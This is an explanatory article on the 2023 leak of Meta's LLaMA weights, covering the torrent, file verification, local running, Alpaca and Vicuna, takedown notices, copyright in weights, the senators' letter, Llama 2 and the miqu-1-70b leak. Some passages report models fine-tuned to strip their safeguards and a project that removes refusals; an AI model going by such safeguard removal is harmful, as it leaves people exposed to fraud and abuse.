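Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who publishes as shawwn, faced a wait of more than 16 hours for the torrent to finish. Presser looked through the files that had already arrived and found a script containing the leaker's own download link from Meta. The link still worked, and it delivered all four models in 19 minutes, at about 200 megabytes per second compared with about 11 for the torrent. Presser had also compiled Books3, one of the two collections of books in LLaMA's training data.

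Presser published the link on the night of 4 to 5 March, and Meta disabled it within about two hours. In *llama-dl*, the page for the download script, shawwn noted the closure at 2:43 a.m. US Central time and a replacement at 3:58 a.m., hosted on Cloudflare's R2 storage service. Most storage companies charge per gigabyte downloaded, which would have made sharing 235 GB with thousands of people expensive, but R2 had no such charge. According to shawwn, the new copy took 98 minutes to download at 40 megabytes per second. Presser's announcement had more than 140,000 views by 6 March. Presser assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the models, but had no count.

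### Who leaked it

The leaker's name is not public. Meta's instructions explain how the link could have ended up in the torrent. According to the README of the *LLaMA* repository, each approved applicant received an email with a signed web address, which contains a code the server checks before it sends anything. The applicant had to paste this address into a script called download.sh and run it. Anyone who then shared the whole folder would also have shared the script with the address still in it.

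Presser inferred that the leaker was an approved applicant, not a Meta employee, and that Meta could identify the person by checking the link against its list of links sent to applicants. Both inferences are reasonable, but a match would identify only the applicant who had received the link, and that person could have shared it or the files with someone else. Analytics India Magazine reported a few days later that Meta did not seem to have taken any action.

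The name llamanon appeared again on 4 March, as the signature on *LLaMA INT8 Inference guide*, which explained how to run the models on a home computer and asked readers to keep sharing the files. Anyone could have signed the guide that way, so the signature is weak evidence about the leaker.

Analytics India Magazine also wrote that llamanon had left a "unique identifier code" in the leaked model. The phrase probably refers to the download link. A user on Meta's repository wondered whether Meta had hidden a mark in the weights to trace leaks, but no evidence of one has emerged.

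### Checking the copy

Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer, compared the leaked files with the official ones that Meta distributed and told The Verge that they matched. If his official copy came from a different applicant's link than the leaked copy did, Meta probably did not watermark the weights for each recipient, since the two copies would have differed.

Presser made a similar check. A torrent includes a short fingerprint of every piece of its files, and a torrent program shares a piece only if it matches its fingerprint. Presser downloaded the models through Meta's link and then opened the folder in a torrent program, which began sharing immediately. This meant that every file was identical to the one in the torrent. Because Presser had used the leaker's own link, the check could not have detected a personal watermark, but it did show that nobody had altered the files after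 downloading them. Meta quickly closed the link, which is good evidence that it led to Meta's servers.

Meta refused to tell The Verge whether the files were genuine. It acknowledged only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", and according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta did not deny the leak.

The file sizes also match the paper. LLaMA stores each weight in two bytes, so the number of weights is roughly half the number of bytes.

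| Folder | Weights files | Bytes | Weights at two bytes each | Weights in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1 | 13,476,939,516 | 6.74 billion | 6.7 billion |
| 13B | 2 | 26,032,669,398 | 13.02 billion | 13.0 billion |
| 30B | 4 | 65,063,052,396 | 32.53 billion | 32.5 billion |
| 65B | 8 | 130,591,675,592 | 65.30 billion | 65.2 billion |
| **Total** | **15** | **235,164,336,902** | **117.58 billion** | **117.4 billion** |

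The whole download was 235,164,838,073 bytes. The remaining 501,171 bytes are the vocabulary file and a few small settings and checksum files. The table also shows that the third model had 33 billion weights, as the paper said, and that Meta had mislabelled the folder. Two people had asked on Meta's repository on 2 March whether that figure or the 30 billion in the download script was correct.

The smallest model's file size can be checked more exactly. Each layer has four attention matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 and three feed-forward matrices. The paper sets the feed-forward inner width at two-thirds of four times the model's width, or 10,923. Meta's code rounds this up to a multiple of 256, which makes each feed-forward matrix 4,096 × 11,008. With two lists of 4,096 scaling factors, a layer holds 202,383,360 weights. Thirty-two layers, two vocabulary matrices of 32,000 × 4,096 and a final list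 of scaling factors bring the total to 6,738,415,616 weights, or 13,476,831,232 bytes. The file is 108,284 bytes longer, about the space needed to record the names and shapes of the matrices.

The same calculation for the largest model gives 65.29 billion weights, so the paper's 65.2 seems to be truncated rather than rounded. These calculations confirm the architecture and the number format, but a file of random numbers could have the same length. The comparisons by Di Ferrante and Presser are the evidence that these were Meta's trained weights.

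### What outsiders learned

The leak revealed almost nothing new about LLaMA's design. In the days after the announcement, readers had asked for the vocabulary size and the maximum text length, which they could not find in the paper. The vocabulary file in the torrent showed that the vocabulary had 32,000 tokens. The maximum length, 2,048 tokens, is not visible in the weight matrices because LLaMA encodes position with rotations calculated from a formula instead of storing a row of numbers for each position.

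The torrent let people test the model themselves. Presser told The Verge that the largest public language model until then had 20 billion weights, but BLOOM, which had already been openly released, had 176 billion. Touvron and colleagues mention BLOOM but rank it well below Chinchilla and PaLM. CyberScoop described LLaMA as the most powerful language model available to the public, which is more accurate than a comparison by size.

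Early impressions were poor. On 2 March one user reported getting no decent results from the 7B or 13B model. Asked to explain the theory of relativity, the model produced a muddled passage about spaceships of different lengths. Prompted with "10 steps to build a website" and the number 1, it repeated the phrase for every number up to ten. Presser wrote that the general opinion on Twitter was that LLaMA was far worse than GPT-3, and at first suspected that Meta had exaggerated its results.

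Part of the trouble was that people were using LLaMA like OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. LLaMA was a base model, so it continued whatever text it received. Presser recommended giving it the start of a sentence to finish, such as "Simply put, the theory of relativity is", instead of asking a question.

Presser put most of the blame on the settings in Meta's example code. A separate part of the program, the sampler, chooses each token at random, favouring those the model has scored highly. A token with score s has a probability proportional to exp(s/T), where T is the temperature. A low temperature makes the sampler keep to the most likely tokens. The sampler can also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities reach a chosen total. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared.

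Meta's code used a temperature of 0.8 and top-p sampling, with no repetition penalty. Presser lowered the temperature to 0.7 and added top-k and a repetition penalty. The model then wrote a detailed autobiography of Data, the android from *Star Trek*, and Presser judged the model very close to the largest GPT-3.

The missing repetition penalty was probably the more important fault, because a temperature of 0.7 is not dramatically different from 0.8. If one token scores two points higher than another, the sampler is 12 times as likely to choose it at 0.8 and 17 times as likely at 0.7. Another user, MacsHeadroom, also got good results with a fairly high repetition penalty, but combined it with a fairly high temperature. Neither user ran a controlled test. Some of Presser's improvement may also have come from using a larger model, since the earlier disappointing results were from the 30B model,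 which had not seemed to know who *Star Trek*'s Captain Picard was.

Bad samples did not contradict the scores in the paper. For multiple-choice tests, Touvron and colleagues took whichever of the given answers the model rated most likely, which required no sampling. For programming tests, the model wrote its own answers, at a temperature of 0.1 when it had one attempt and 0.8 when it had up to 100. The higher temperature makes answers more varied, which improves the chance that at least one of many is right but does not help a person reading a single answer.

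### From server to laptop

People who downloaded the weights still needed hardware that could run them. Stella Biderman, the director of EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people did not own a machine able to run the largest LLaMA. Meta had split that 65B model into eight files, each meant for a separate processor.

Even the 7B model failed to load on many graphics cards with 16 GB of memory, although its weights take up only 13.5 GB. The model also has to store the keys and values of earlier tokens, which take up about half a megabyte per token (32 layers × 2 × 4,096 numbers). Meta's example was set up for 32 texts at once, whose keys and values would need 17 GB at 1,024 tokens per text. Users found they could reduce the number of texts to one. On 4 March one of them had the model running on a rented 16 GB card, where it produced 256 tokens in 19 seconds.

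Quantizing the weights to 8 bits each shrinks the 65B model from 131 GB to about 65 GB, so it fits on a single A100, an Nvidia data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory. By 5 March MacsHeadroom was running it that way for $1.50 an hour and considered the output at least as good as GPT-3's. llamanon's guide applied the same method to home graphics cards, and Analytics India Magazine reported that the 7B model ran on an RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card.

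On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, which ran LLaMA at 4 bits per weight on an ordinary MacBook. *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (Willison, 2023) reports that this reduced the 7B model to 4 GB and the 13B model to just under 8 GB. These sizes are closer to 5 bits per weight than 4 because they include the scaling factor stored with each block of weights. Willison, a British software developer, had the 7B model working on a laptop the same night and the 13B model the next morning.

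Others tried smaller devices. On 12 March Artem Andreenko ran the 7B model on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyists' computer, at about ten seconds per token. Its 4 GB of memory was only about the size of the model, so it probably had to keep fetching weights from its memory card. The next day Anish Thite ran the model on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. These were demonstrations, since a 100-word answer would have taken the phone about an hour. Willison (2023) also noted in *Monday, 13th March 2023* that a team called Nolano was already trying 3 bits per weight.

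llama.cpp soon became useful for other models. At the end of March Willison (2023) noted that Gerganov had added support for Cerebras-GPT, a model with a licence that allowed commercial use, to the library underneath it. Programmers still maintain llama.cpp, and many programs for running models at home depend on it.

### Alpaca and Vicuna

In the interview of 6 March, Presser predicted that someone would turn LLaMA into a personal ChatGPT within two years. A week later, researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA 7B that followed instructions. OpenAI had made ChatGPT partly by having people rate its answers and training it on the ratings. The Stanford team used a simpler method, fine-tuning LLaMA on 52,000 examples of instructions with good answers.

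An OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote the examples. The team started from 175 tasks that people had written, had the model invent more in the same style, and paid OpenAI less than $500 for the full set. The fine-tuning took three hours on eight A100s and cost less than $100. Touvron and colleagues needed about 21 days on 2,048 A100s to train LLaMA 65B, which would cost about $2 million at Presser's figure of $2 an hour to rent each A100. Alpaca started from a smaller model, and it was cheap because Meta had already paid for that model's expensive training.

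Five students compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times. With so few comparisons, Alpaca's true win rate could easily have been seven percentage points higher or lower. The students were also on the team that built Alpaca, and the questions were of the same general kind as its training examples. The test supports the claim that Alpaca could imitate text-davinci-003 on short everyday requests, but it does not show that the two models were equally knowledgeable.

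A group led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, followed with Vicuna at the end of March. They fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a website called ShareGPT. The conversations were longer than Alpaca's examples and often went back and forth several times. The training cost about $300.

The Vicuna group put 80 questions to each chatbot and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, score the answers from 1 to 10. Vicuna's total was 92 per cent of ChatGPT's, which the group announced as more than 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. That figure is hard to interpret, because a weak answer with a confident tone may still get 7 points where a correct one gets 8. The group itself called the evaluation unscientific and found GPT-4 unreliable at judging answers about mathematics and programming. All these results are now of historical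 interest, because the openly released Qwen 3.8 27B, which Willison was running on a laptop in November 2026, is far more capable than any LLaMA of 2023 or the chatbots people made from it.

Neither project needed the leak, since both came from universities, the kind of applicant Meta had said it would approve, and presumably worked with official copies. The developer of the chatbot BasedGPT said that his copy was a legitimate download, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Gerganov's program contains no weights and works equally well with an approved copy. In April, Justine (2023), a programmer who had made llama.cpp load models faster, told new users to request access from Meta.

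Presser's tests and mirror depended on the leak, as did llamanon's guide and the experiments by people on 4chan. The leak also greatly increased the number of people who could use the universities' work. To respect Meta's licence, the Vicuna group at first published only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, and Stanford later did the same for Alpaca. Users had to add these differences to the original weights to get a working model. This procedure was meant for people Meta had approved, but it worked just as well with the torrented weights. Users also shared the combined weights. In *Could someone put this file in a torrent, please?*, edmundronald asked for a torrent of a Vicuna file on Hugging Face. Another user replied that one already existed, and a third suggested that the torrent would survive if Meta had the page taken down.

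## Meta's response: takedown notices, Senate questions and the open release of Llama 2

Meta acknowledged attempts to get round its approval process but defended the way it had released LLaMA. A spokesperson told Vice that the company still believed its strategy balanced "responsibility and openness". Meta also said it would continue its open research, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023). The Guardian's *TechScape* (2023) printed the same statement, then asked whether Meta would now "throw lawyers at the problem" or accept that LLaMA was likely to become the world's most widely used AI model. Meta sent takedown notices in March and released a much more open successor in July.

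### The takedown notices

In the week after the leak, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, posted a notice about a user's copy of LLaMA and warned others not to upload the weights. The notice said Meta had "requested a takedown of this published model" as an unauthorised distribution of its property. Vice attributed the notice to GitHub, but it was probably Hugging Face's own, since its wording closely resembles that of the notice Hugging Face attached to Stable Diffusion 1.5 the previous October.

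On 20 March, a contractor called OpSec Online sent GitHub a takedown notice on Meta's behalf (Meta, 2023). The notice named one project, llama-dl, which contained Shawn Presser's download script. Other users had made hundreds of forks, or copies under their own accounts. The contractor had looked at a "representative number" of these and believed that all or most of them infringed in the same way. Because the original and its forks totalled more than 100 projects, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 of them.

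The project contained the script but not the weights. Meta's complaint also covered "facilitating" downloads, so it could apply to a script, but only if copyright protected the files that the script downloaded. Anlatan had a stronger claim in November 2022, when it complained to GitHub about copied source code. Meta identified its protected work as LLaMA, with a link to the February announcement, and did not explain why copyright would cover it. Much of the notice was standard text about "streaming" and permission to "exhibit", which suits films better than language models. GitHub also could not do anything about the torrent.

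### The counter-notice

Under the DMCA, a website that promptly removes material after a notice avoids liability for its users' infringement, and it doesn't have to decide whether the complaint is right. The user can object by sending a counter-notice, which states under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. According to GitHub's *Guide to submitting a DMCA counter notice*, the user must also give a physical address and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The website restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner has sued.

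A counter-notice for llama-dl, dated 31 March 2023, circulated online, but nobody could have filed it in that form because it has blanks for the sender's name, address and telephone number. A chatbot probably wrote it, because the text follows an instruction to draft a reply arguing that nobody can copyright a neural network trained on public data. The counter-notice also confuses publicly available writing with writing in the public domain, which is free of copyright.

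The user filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not cover the material, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarises a Business Insider report by Kali Hays. GitHub restored the material, and Meta appears to have taken no further legal action. It is unclear whether the user adapted the circulating draft. The law requires a website to restore material when the owner doesn't sue, so GitHub was not endorsing the user's argument. A lawsuit would have gained Meta little, since the torrent would have survived it, and would have risked a ruling that copyright does not protect weights.

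### Copyright and the training process

Copyright protects original expression by a human author, so it covers the program that runs LLaMA, which people wrote. The weights are harder to classify because nobody wrote them. In the simplest form of training, software calculates how steeply the model's error would rise if a particular weight increased. It multiplies that slope by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a slope of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight of 0.0137 becomes 0.01364. The software repeats this for billions of weights, many thousands of times. Engineers choose the data, the architecture and the learning rate, but not the individual weights, which they could not have predicted.

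Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* discusses several objections to copyright in weights under European law. The objection that weights are numbers is weak, since compiled software is also numerical and unreadable to people. The lack of human control is a more serious objection. A developer could reply that its engineers directed the training as a whole, much as a photographer uses a camera without placing each dot in the picture. The article accepts that such high-level control might be enough, but considers the link between the engineers' decisions and the final numbers debatable.

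According to the article, the hardest objection to overcome is that weights are functional. The European Union's Court of Justice has held that expression dictated by its technical function is not original, and a weight is useful only for its effect on the calculation. One answer is that function doesn't dictate the whole file, since reordering the units in a layer leaves the output unchanged. But chance, not an engineer's creative choice, determines their order, so this answer strengthens the objection about human control.

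It is well established that United States copyright law requires a human author. Picker (2025), in *Copyright*, reprints a court opinion that traces the requirement through the Copyright Office's manuals to 1973. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged it by trying to register a picture that listed an AI system as its only author. The Office refused, and the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that a human must have authored a work "in the first instance". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, and the New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* calls that decision the "final nail in the coffin".

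Thaler's defeat does not settle whether copyright protects weights, since a developer would name its engineers as the authors. The second part of the US Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, is more relevant, though it concerns text and pictures that people make with AI. The vast majority of commenters on the subject agreed that copyright does not protect material generated wholly by AI, but they disagreed about works with some human contribution. The Office concluded that writing a prompt is generally not enough, because the user does not control how the system turns the prompt into a finished work. A developer who chooses training data and settings has a similar problem. The analogy is imperfect, since engineers have far more influence over training than a user has over one picture, but it counts against copyright in weights.

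The expense of training does not support a claim to copyright either. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that a telephone company could not claim copyright in a directory for the work of compiling it, without some creativity. The arguments against copyright in weights therefore look stronger in both the United States and Europe, although none of these decisions was about weights.

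Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v. Meta* covers a July 2023 lawsuit against Meta by authors including the comedian Sarah Silverman. They claimed, among other things, that LLaMA was itself a derivative work of their books, which could have given them rights over the model. The judge rejected that claim, but this did not establish that Meta had copyright in LLaMA, because a file can be free of other people's rights without belonging to anyone. Plagiarism Today noted that commentators such as Franklin Graves found it ironic that Meta had trained LLaMA on copyrighted works and then used copyright to protect the result.

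### Database rights, secrecy and contract

The European Union has a separate right for databases, which requires substantial investment but no creativity. It lasts 15 years, and a substantial new investment in the contents can start a new term. The article from Wolters Kluwer argues that weights could qualify. A database must be a collection of independent items that people can access individually, and the Court of Justice has interpreted this broadly enough to include a topographical map. But the investment must go into obtaining, checking or presenting existing items, not into creating them, and training creates the weights.

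The article replies that the numbers already exist, in a sense, in the training data, and that training collects and organises them. That description poorly fits a process that starts with random numbers and adjusts them. A single weight means nothing without the others around it, whereas a point on a map is useful by itself. Even if the argument succeeded, only people and companies based in the EU could claim the right. Meta, an American company, could not have used it, but the French company Mistral, which responded far more mildly to its own leak, could have tried.

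Trade secret law does not require an author either. In the United States it protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights that never leave a company's servers fit this definition well. LLaMA's were a less clear case, since Meta had sent them to many outsiders, though under a restrictive licence. Once the torrent had spread, anyone could obtain them. Meta might still have sought damages from the leaker, but it would have struggled to argue against later downloaders that the files were secret.

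In a similar case in 2004, a California appeals court lifted an order against Andrew Bunner, who had reposted a program for decoding DVDs. The DVD industry had obtained the order by arguing that the program revealed a trade secret, but the court found that copies had already spread so widely that the secret was probably lost.

A contract is simpler to enforce, but it binds only those who agreed to it. The applicant whose download link ended up in the torrent had presumably accepted Meta's licence, while people who found the torrent on 4chan had not. A contract can also divide ownership between the parties without settling whether copyright exists. A later Llama licence, for example, gives users ownership of their modifications, subject to Meta's ownership of the original materials.

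Meta was still asserting its rights in 2026, by then over models it had released openly. By May it had sent a legal notice about Llama derivatives to Heretic, a project that develops software to remove refusals from language models. According to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*, the project removed the models from all its repositories. Because it complied, no court had to consider Meta's claim.

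### Predictions of spam and phishing

The cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish called releasing such models "a terrible idea" and told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts", The Verge reported. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was more concerned about unknown abilities. He argued that because nobody fully understands what these models can do, every widely distributed model increases the chance that someone will discover a dangerous ability. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all". Most of the public still had no approved access, but any malicious person who looked for the model could get it.

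Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, were sceptical. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, they pointed out that people had long predicted a wave of malicious use and that models such as GPT-J had been public for years, yet they knew of no documented cases apart from one research study. They doubted that such cases had gone unnoticed, because there were many reports of misuse without malicious intent, such as students cheating on homework and a science-fiction magazine being flooded with machine-written stories.

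Kapoor and Narayanan also doubted that better writing would help spammers much. Sending emails is already cheap, and the hard part is finding the few people who will fall for a fraud. Some spammers deliberately make their messages unconvincing, so that anyone who answers is likely to be an easy victim. This argument holds only if replying to sceptical people takes up the spammer's time. But a language model could handle those conversations too, and Kapoor and Narayanan thought that personalised conversation was probably the biggest threat these models posed for fraud and disinformation.

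They proposed waiting a few months and reconsidering the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use. But an absence of reports would have been only weak evidence, because not all misuse gets noticed. Teachers and editors complain when machine-written text reaches them, but someone who receives a phishing email usually cannot tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which one. OpenAI can look for abuse in its records of ChatGPT conversations, but nobody has such records for LLaMA running on private computers.

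There was little early evidence of harm from LLaMA. People used it to write Tinder profiles and messages. The New York Times (2023) reported that Stanford researchers had shown it could easily produce racist material, but this was a test of the model's abilities rather than a case of misuse. A year after the leak, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) concluded in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that existing research was insufficient to show how much risk open models added beyond that of older technology. They argued that a useful risk assessment has to account for what criminals could do without such models.

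Later evidence of harm is stronger, though it mostly concerns other models. Casper and colleagues report that altered versions of open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also mention language models fine-tuned for malicious tasks, and thousands of others fine-tuned to disable their safeguards.

In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys published a 293-day study of thousands of language models that people run on their own computers and have left accessible from the internet. Many were variants of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The researchers warned that criminals could take the models over to send spam or phishing messages. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the researchers could read the standing instructions of about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5 per cent of these could enable harmful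 activity, or just under 2 per cent of all the models observed. In hundreds of cases, someone had deliberately removed the safeguards. Meta declined to answer questions about developers' responsibility for such misuse, but pointed to its safety tools and its guide to responsible use.

The study measured the potential for harm and did not count victims. Even so, Kapoor and Narayanan's observation that malicious use was undocumented no longer holds for open models in general. Ladish's prediction is harder to judge because no comparable evidence links a wave of spam to the leaked LLaMA. The leak can explain only a small part of the later harm, since four and a half months after it anyone could legally download a better model from Meta.

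### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how the company had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA (US Senate, 2023). Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. They put "leak" in quotation marks because they thought Meta should have known that the model would spread.

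The number of recipients supports them on this. The New York Times later reported that Meta gave LLaMA to 4,000 outside researchers. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would have been 98 per cent. Many applicants were still waiting for access when the torrent appeared, but even with 500 recipients the chance would have been 39 per cent.

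The senators acknowledged that open models help researchers find and fix weaknesses and can keep a few large companies from dominating AI. But they objected that Meta appeared to have released LLaMA without a meaningful risk assessment. As an example, they said ChatGPT would refuse to write a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and asks for money, while LLaMA would write it.

The senators were comparing a finished chatbot with a base model. Meta could have trained LLaMA to refuse, but anyone with the weights could have undone that training. The senators also misused a statistic when they wrote that pornographic deepfakes feature women "96% of the time". According to the headline of the article they cited, 96 per cent of deepfake videos are pornographic.

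The senators asked nine questions and wanted answers by 15 June. Among other things, they asked how Meta had chosen the researchers, what it had done to stop them from sharing the files, and whether it had considered keeping the model on its own servers and giving researchers access there. They also requested copies of any takedown notices and asked whether Meta had trained LLaMA on data from Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp users. It is unclear whether Meta replied. Six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2, a more capable model with far fewer restrictions.

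### Llama 2 and its licence

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, with Microsoft as its main partner. It came in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, each as a base model and a chat model. Businesses as well as researchers could use the models for free. People still had to fill in a form and accept a licence, but Meta no longer restricted access to selected researchers. The Guardian had reported accusations of Western bias in Meta's earlier selection.

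The licence was more restrictive than an ordinary open-source licence. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out needed separate permission, which Meta could refuse. This affected only a few of Meta's largest competitors. Nobody could use Llama 2 or its output to improve large language models that weren't derived from Llama 2. Users had to follow a policy that banned fraud and other harmful activities. Anyone who sued Meta claiming that Llama 2 infringed their intellectual property lost the right to use the model.

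Meta called Llama 2 open source, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, disagreed because the licence excluded some users and some purposes. "Open weights" is a more accurate term. Meta's ability to enforce these restrictions depends partly on whether copyright covers the weights, which is unresolved. If it does, people may copy them only under Meta's conditions. Otherwise, Meta has to rely mainly on contract, and people who got the files from someone else can argue that they never agreed to one.

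Meta documented its safety work on Llama 2 much more fully than it had for LLaMA. Its paper describes tests in which more than 350 people tried to provoke harmful answers. Meta also held back a version with 34 billion weights because it had not had time to test it sufficiently. But Meta fine-tuned only the chat models to refuse requests, so a user could probably still have got the base models to write the note impersonating someone's son.

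### Whether the leak made Meta more open

Meta's internal debate about openness began before LLaMA leaked, according to The New York Times. This complicates the common explanation that Meta released Llama 2 openly because the leak had already made LLaMA widely available. About six weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, urged Zuckerberg to match OpenAI's technology. LeCun had long argued that publishing Meta's work would attract outside developers and help the company improve faster. Zuckerberg told him that evening, "I think you're right".

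Researchers in Paris already had a model called Genesis and wanted to release it openly. Meta's legal and policy teams objected, reminding Zuckerberg of the uproar over hate speech and misinformation on Facebook. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned that an open approach could attract regulators. In late January, Zuckerberg told executives that Meta would reorganise and speed up its AI work. The company then renamed the model LLaMA and gave it to approved researchers, which looks like a compromise between LeCun's position and the lawyers'.

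Meta also began training Llama 2 in January 2023, according to the model's documentation, but that does not show how Meta planned to release it. Two months later, Meta was still trying to remove copies of the first LLaMA, so the leak did not immediately persuade the company to release the weights to everyone.

Zuckerberg publicly gave business and safety reasons for releasing models openly. When Meta released Llama 2, he wrote that open models let more people build new products and find problems. In a longer letter in July 2024, he added that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed technology and did not make its money by selling access to models. The senators had noted in June 2023 that LeCun considered open models key to Meta's commercial success. These statements can't rule out that the leak influenced Meta's executives, who would have had little reason to credit it because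 it was embarrassing.

The leak probably helped those at Meta who favoured openness, by strengthening an argument that Zuckerberg had already begun to accept. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI had feared that it would make companies less willing to share models, but Meta also saw programmers quickly get LLaMA running on laptops and phones, the kind of outside work LeCun had hoped for. More than 100,000 people had asked for access. Some of the lawyers' fears had come true, since Meta had lost control of the model and two senators had complained, but there had been no obvious disaster. None of this forced Meta to release Llama 2, a new model that it could have kept on its own servers.

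## The miqu-1-70b upload of January 2024

The next major leak came from Mistral AI, a company that had built on Llama 2. Mistral started in Paris in the spring of 2023, and two of its three founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had worked on the first LLaMA at Meta. By January 2024 Mistral was publishing some of its models and selling access to its best one.

Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, on 27 September 2023 through a magnet link, which opens a torrent. The model had about half as many weights as Llama 2 13B but beat it on every test in the paper's comparison, according to *Mistral 7B* (2023). After a researcher posted some of the model's answers, Mistral added a note that the instruction-following version had no "moderation mechanism", according to 404 Media's *260 Million AI Company Releases Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions on Murder*.

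Mixtral followed on 8 December. Willison recounts in *Mixtral of experts* that Mistral tweeted a link to an 87 GB torrent without explanation and described the model three days later. Mixtral has several alternative feed-forward parts in each layer and uses only some of them for each token, which makes it fast for its size. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use.

Mistral also offered both models through a new paid service, along with a stronger one, Mistral Medium, whose weights it did not publish. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 1.0* (2023) gives a launch date of 11 December and a maximum text length of 32k tokens, and directs requests for the weights to the company. Mistral had introduced the model as a prototype, according to Second State's *miqu 1 70b* (2024).

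### Three files and a short note

On or about 28 January 2024, a user named miqudev uploaded three quantized versions of a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. VentureBeat reported that an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link on 4chan that day.

| Version | File size | Average bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Two-bit | 25.5 GB | 3.0 |
| Four-bit | 41.4 GB | 4.8 |
| Five-bit | 48.8 GB | 5.7 |

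The averages are correct only if miqu has as many weights as Llama 2 70B. All three files were in llama.cpp's format, which stores the settings and vocabulary together with the weights, so people could run them immediately. The four-bit version could run on two gaming graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each.

In the 491-byte note accompanying *miqu-1-70b*, miqudev called the model the "first model in the potential series", gave Mistral's prompt format, and told users not to change the settings that encode word order. miqudev had tested the model only at a temperature of 1 with top-p sampling at 0.95. The note did not mention a developer, training data or a licence.

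### How strong the clues were

Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, wondered whether the name stood for "MIstral QUantized". It also sounds like Miku, the virtual singer in NovelAI's test prompt. *Add miku.mp4 to the readme*, by modster, proposed a matching video. The name is weak evidence of a link to Mistral, because anyone could have given it to a home-made model to attract attention.

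The prompt format is only slightly better evidence. A chat model works best when its prompts use the same markers as its training examples, and Mistral's format places one marker before each instruction and another after it. Miqu's good answers in this format suggest that its developer trained it with those markers. But the format was public, and Meta's Llama 2 chat models use the same two markers, with extra ones for standing instructions.

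In *miqu-1-70b-sf*, 152334H converted the five-bit file to 16 bits and loaded it with the standard software for Llama models. Miqu has 80 layers, about 69 billion weights and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, like Llama 2 70B. These matches are strong evidence of a shared architecture and rule out Mixtral, but only moderate evidence that Llama 2 was miqu's parent. The vocabulary makes descent somewhat more likely, because miqu uses Llama 2's tokens rather than the different set of 32,000 in Mistral 7B, and Mistral would have had little reason to use Meta's vocabulary in a model it trained from scratch.

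Miqu handles up to 32,768 tokens, eight times the original Llama 2's limit of 4,096. Both models encode word order by rotating the queries and keys in each attention head. The 128 numbers in each query or key form 64 pairs, and at position p the model rotates pair i, counted from 0, by p × b^(−i/64) radians. The base b is 10,000 in Llama 2 and 1,000,000 in miqu.

Over 4,096 tokens, Llama 2's slowest pair turns through 27 degrees. At 32,768 tokens it would reach 217 degrees, far outside the range covered in training. With miqu's base, the same pair turns only 2.3 degrees over 32,768 tokens. The fastest pairs go through every angle many times even in a short text, so they do not have this problem in longer texts.

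miqudev could have edited the base in the file without training anything, but tests of the two-bit version make that unlikely. On a sample of Wikipedia text, its perplexity was 4.65 with a base of 1,000,000 and 5.34 with a base of 10,000. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token: a value of 5 is equivalent to choosing among five equally likely tokens. Since miqu did better with the higher base, someone had presumably trained it that way.

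That person need not have worked at Mistral. Meta had used the same base for Code Llama, its family of programming models, and Nous Research, an open-model group, had already extended Llama 2 70B to 32,000 tokens. Still, the length was consistent with a Mistral model, since Mixtral and Mistral Medium both had a limit of 32k. Users also considered Code Llama 70B, which Meta released the same week, but miqu was much better at general language tasks. On 1,000 questions from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a description, the two-bit miqu scored 86.5 per cent and a two-bit Code Llama 70B scored 76.2.

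French speakers found that miqu could hold a proper conversation in French. French made up only 0.16 per cent of Llama 2's training text, according to Meta's paper, so miqu's fluency suggested further training by someone who cared about the language. A French company was an obvious candidate, but the evidence was only users' impressions, and any developer could have added French text.

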